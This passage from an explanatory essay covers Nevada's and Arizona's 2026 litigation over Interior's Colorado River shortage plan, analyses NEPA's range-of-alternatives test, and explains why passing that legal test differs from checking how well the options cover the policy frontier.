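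Nevada sued three days later. The second of its six claims is that Interior failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, according to Western Water's *Nevada takes Colorado River fight to federal court* (2026). The state argues that the Lower Basin's alternative complied with the law and met the stated purposes better than the option Interior chose, Riquelmy reports in *Nevada files suit over Colorado River plan*. Nevada also objects that Interior didn't properly study how the cuts would affect southern Nevada.

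Nevada warns that it could lose 71 per cent of its water. The final statement's modelling assumes that Nevada bears 5.93 per cent of a shortage under legal priority, so a shortage of 3.6 million acre-feet would take about 213,000 of its 300,000 acre-feet. Experts quoted by Grist call this worst case Nevada's interpretation of the plan. It would happen only if the reservoirs fell further and the Lower Basin states failed to agree on how to share the cuts.

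Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October. The state fears that the largest cuts in years three to ten could effectively dry up the canal that serves Phoenix and Tucson, according to Arizona Water News' *Director Buschatzke Opening Statement on Arizona Filing a motion to intervene* (2026). Nevada wants the court to cancel both the framework and the two-year guidelines, while Arizona wants to keep the guidelines because it helped negotiate the division of cuts they are based on, as a law professor explains in KSUT's *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit* (2026). On 6 November the federal government was asking for more time to respond, according to Klepp's *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (2026).

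No court has yet ruled on the range of alternatives. Nevada appears to have met the burden *Vermont Yankee* placed on challengers, since it told Reclamation in writing which options it wanted studied. *State Farm* helps Nevada less, because Reclamation did consider the Lower Basin's earlier plan and gave a reason for not carrying it forward. Interior can also point to six alternatives, several from outside the government, and to the deference *Seven County* requires. Nevada's claim about alternatives therefore looks difficult to win, though its other claims raise different questions and could still succeed.

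### What a legal pass proves

If Interior wins on this point, the court will have found its range of alternatives defensible given its stated purpose, the comments it received and the reasons it recorded. The judge won't have calculated outcome vectors for the seven states or searched for a policy that beats the chosen one.

In the running example, an agency could probably meet the legal standard with a set of options that covers the frontier poorly. Suppose it compares a, b and e with doing nothing and explains why it studied those three, and nobody mentions c or d. The agency would pass because its options differ widely, serve its purpose and include everything anyone raised. But the Nash rule chooses b from this set instead of c. If the second party had proposed c, the agency would have had to consider it seriously, but could still have rejected it for a good enough reason. NEPA doesn't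 require an agency to choose the best alternative, even when it has studied that alternative in full.

Conversely, an agency that listed all five policies could still lose in court because it left out the no-action option or gave no reasons for its choice. A builder with a legal duty to consider alternatives therefore needs to check coverage and compliance separately.

Much of the evidence for a coverage check may already exist by the time the legal file is complete. Reclamation's web tool had modelled more than 500 strategies, but the legal tests didn't require anyone to compare the final alternatives with them party by party. A builder with a similar collection could use the safe strategies as a reference frontier, then report the largest gap between that frontier and the final alternatives and the party it affects. This would be a harder test than asking whether six alternatives look varied,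 though it wouldn't reveal strategies that no user had thought of, such as repairing the outlets.

The builder should also write the purpose in terms of what the parties need, such as reliable deliveries in dry years, before deciding which settings may vary between options. The case shows why the challenge procedure reopens when a new option becomes the leading one. Interior published its final statement on 31 July and made its decision three weeks later, which left little time for anyone to improve on an option they had just seen for the first time.
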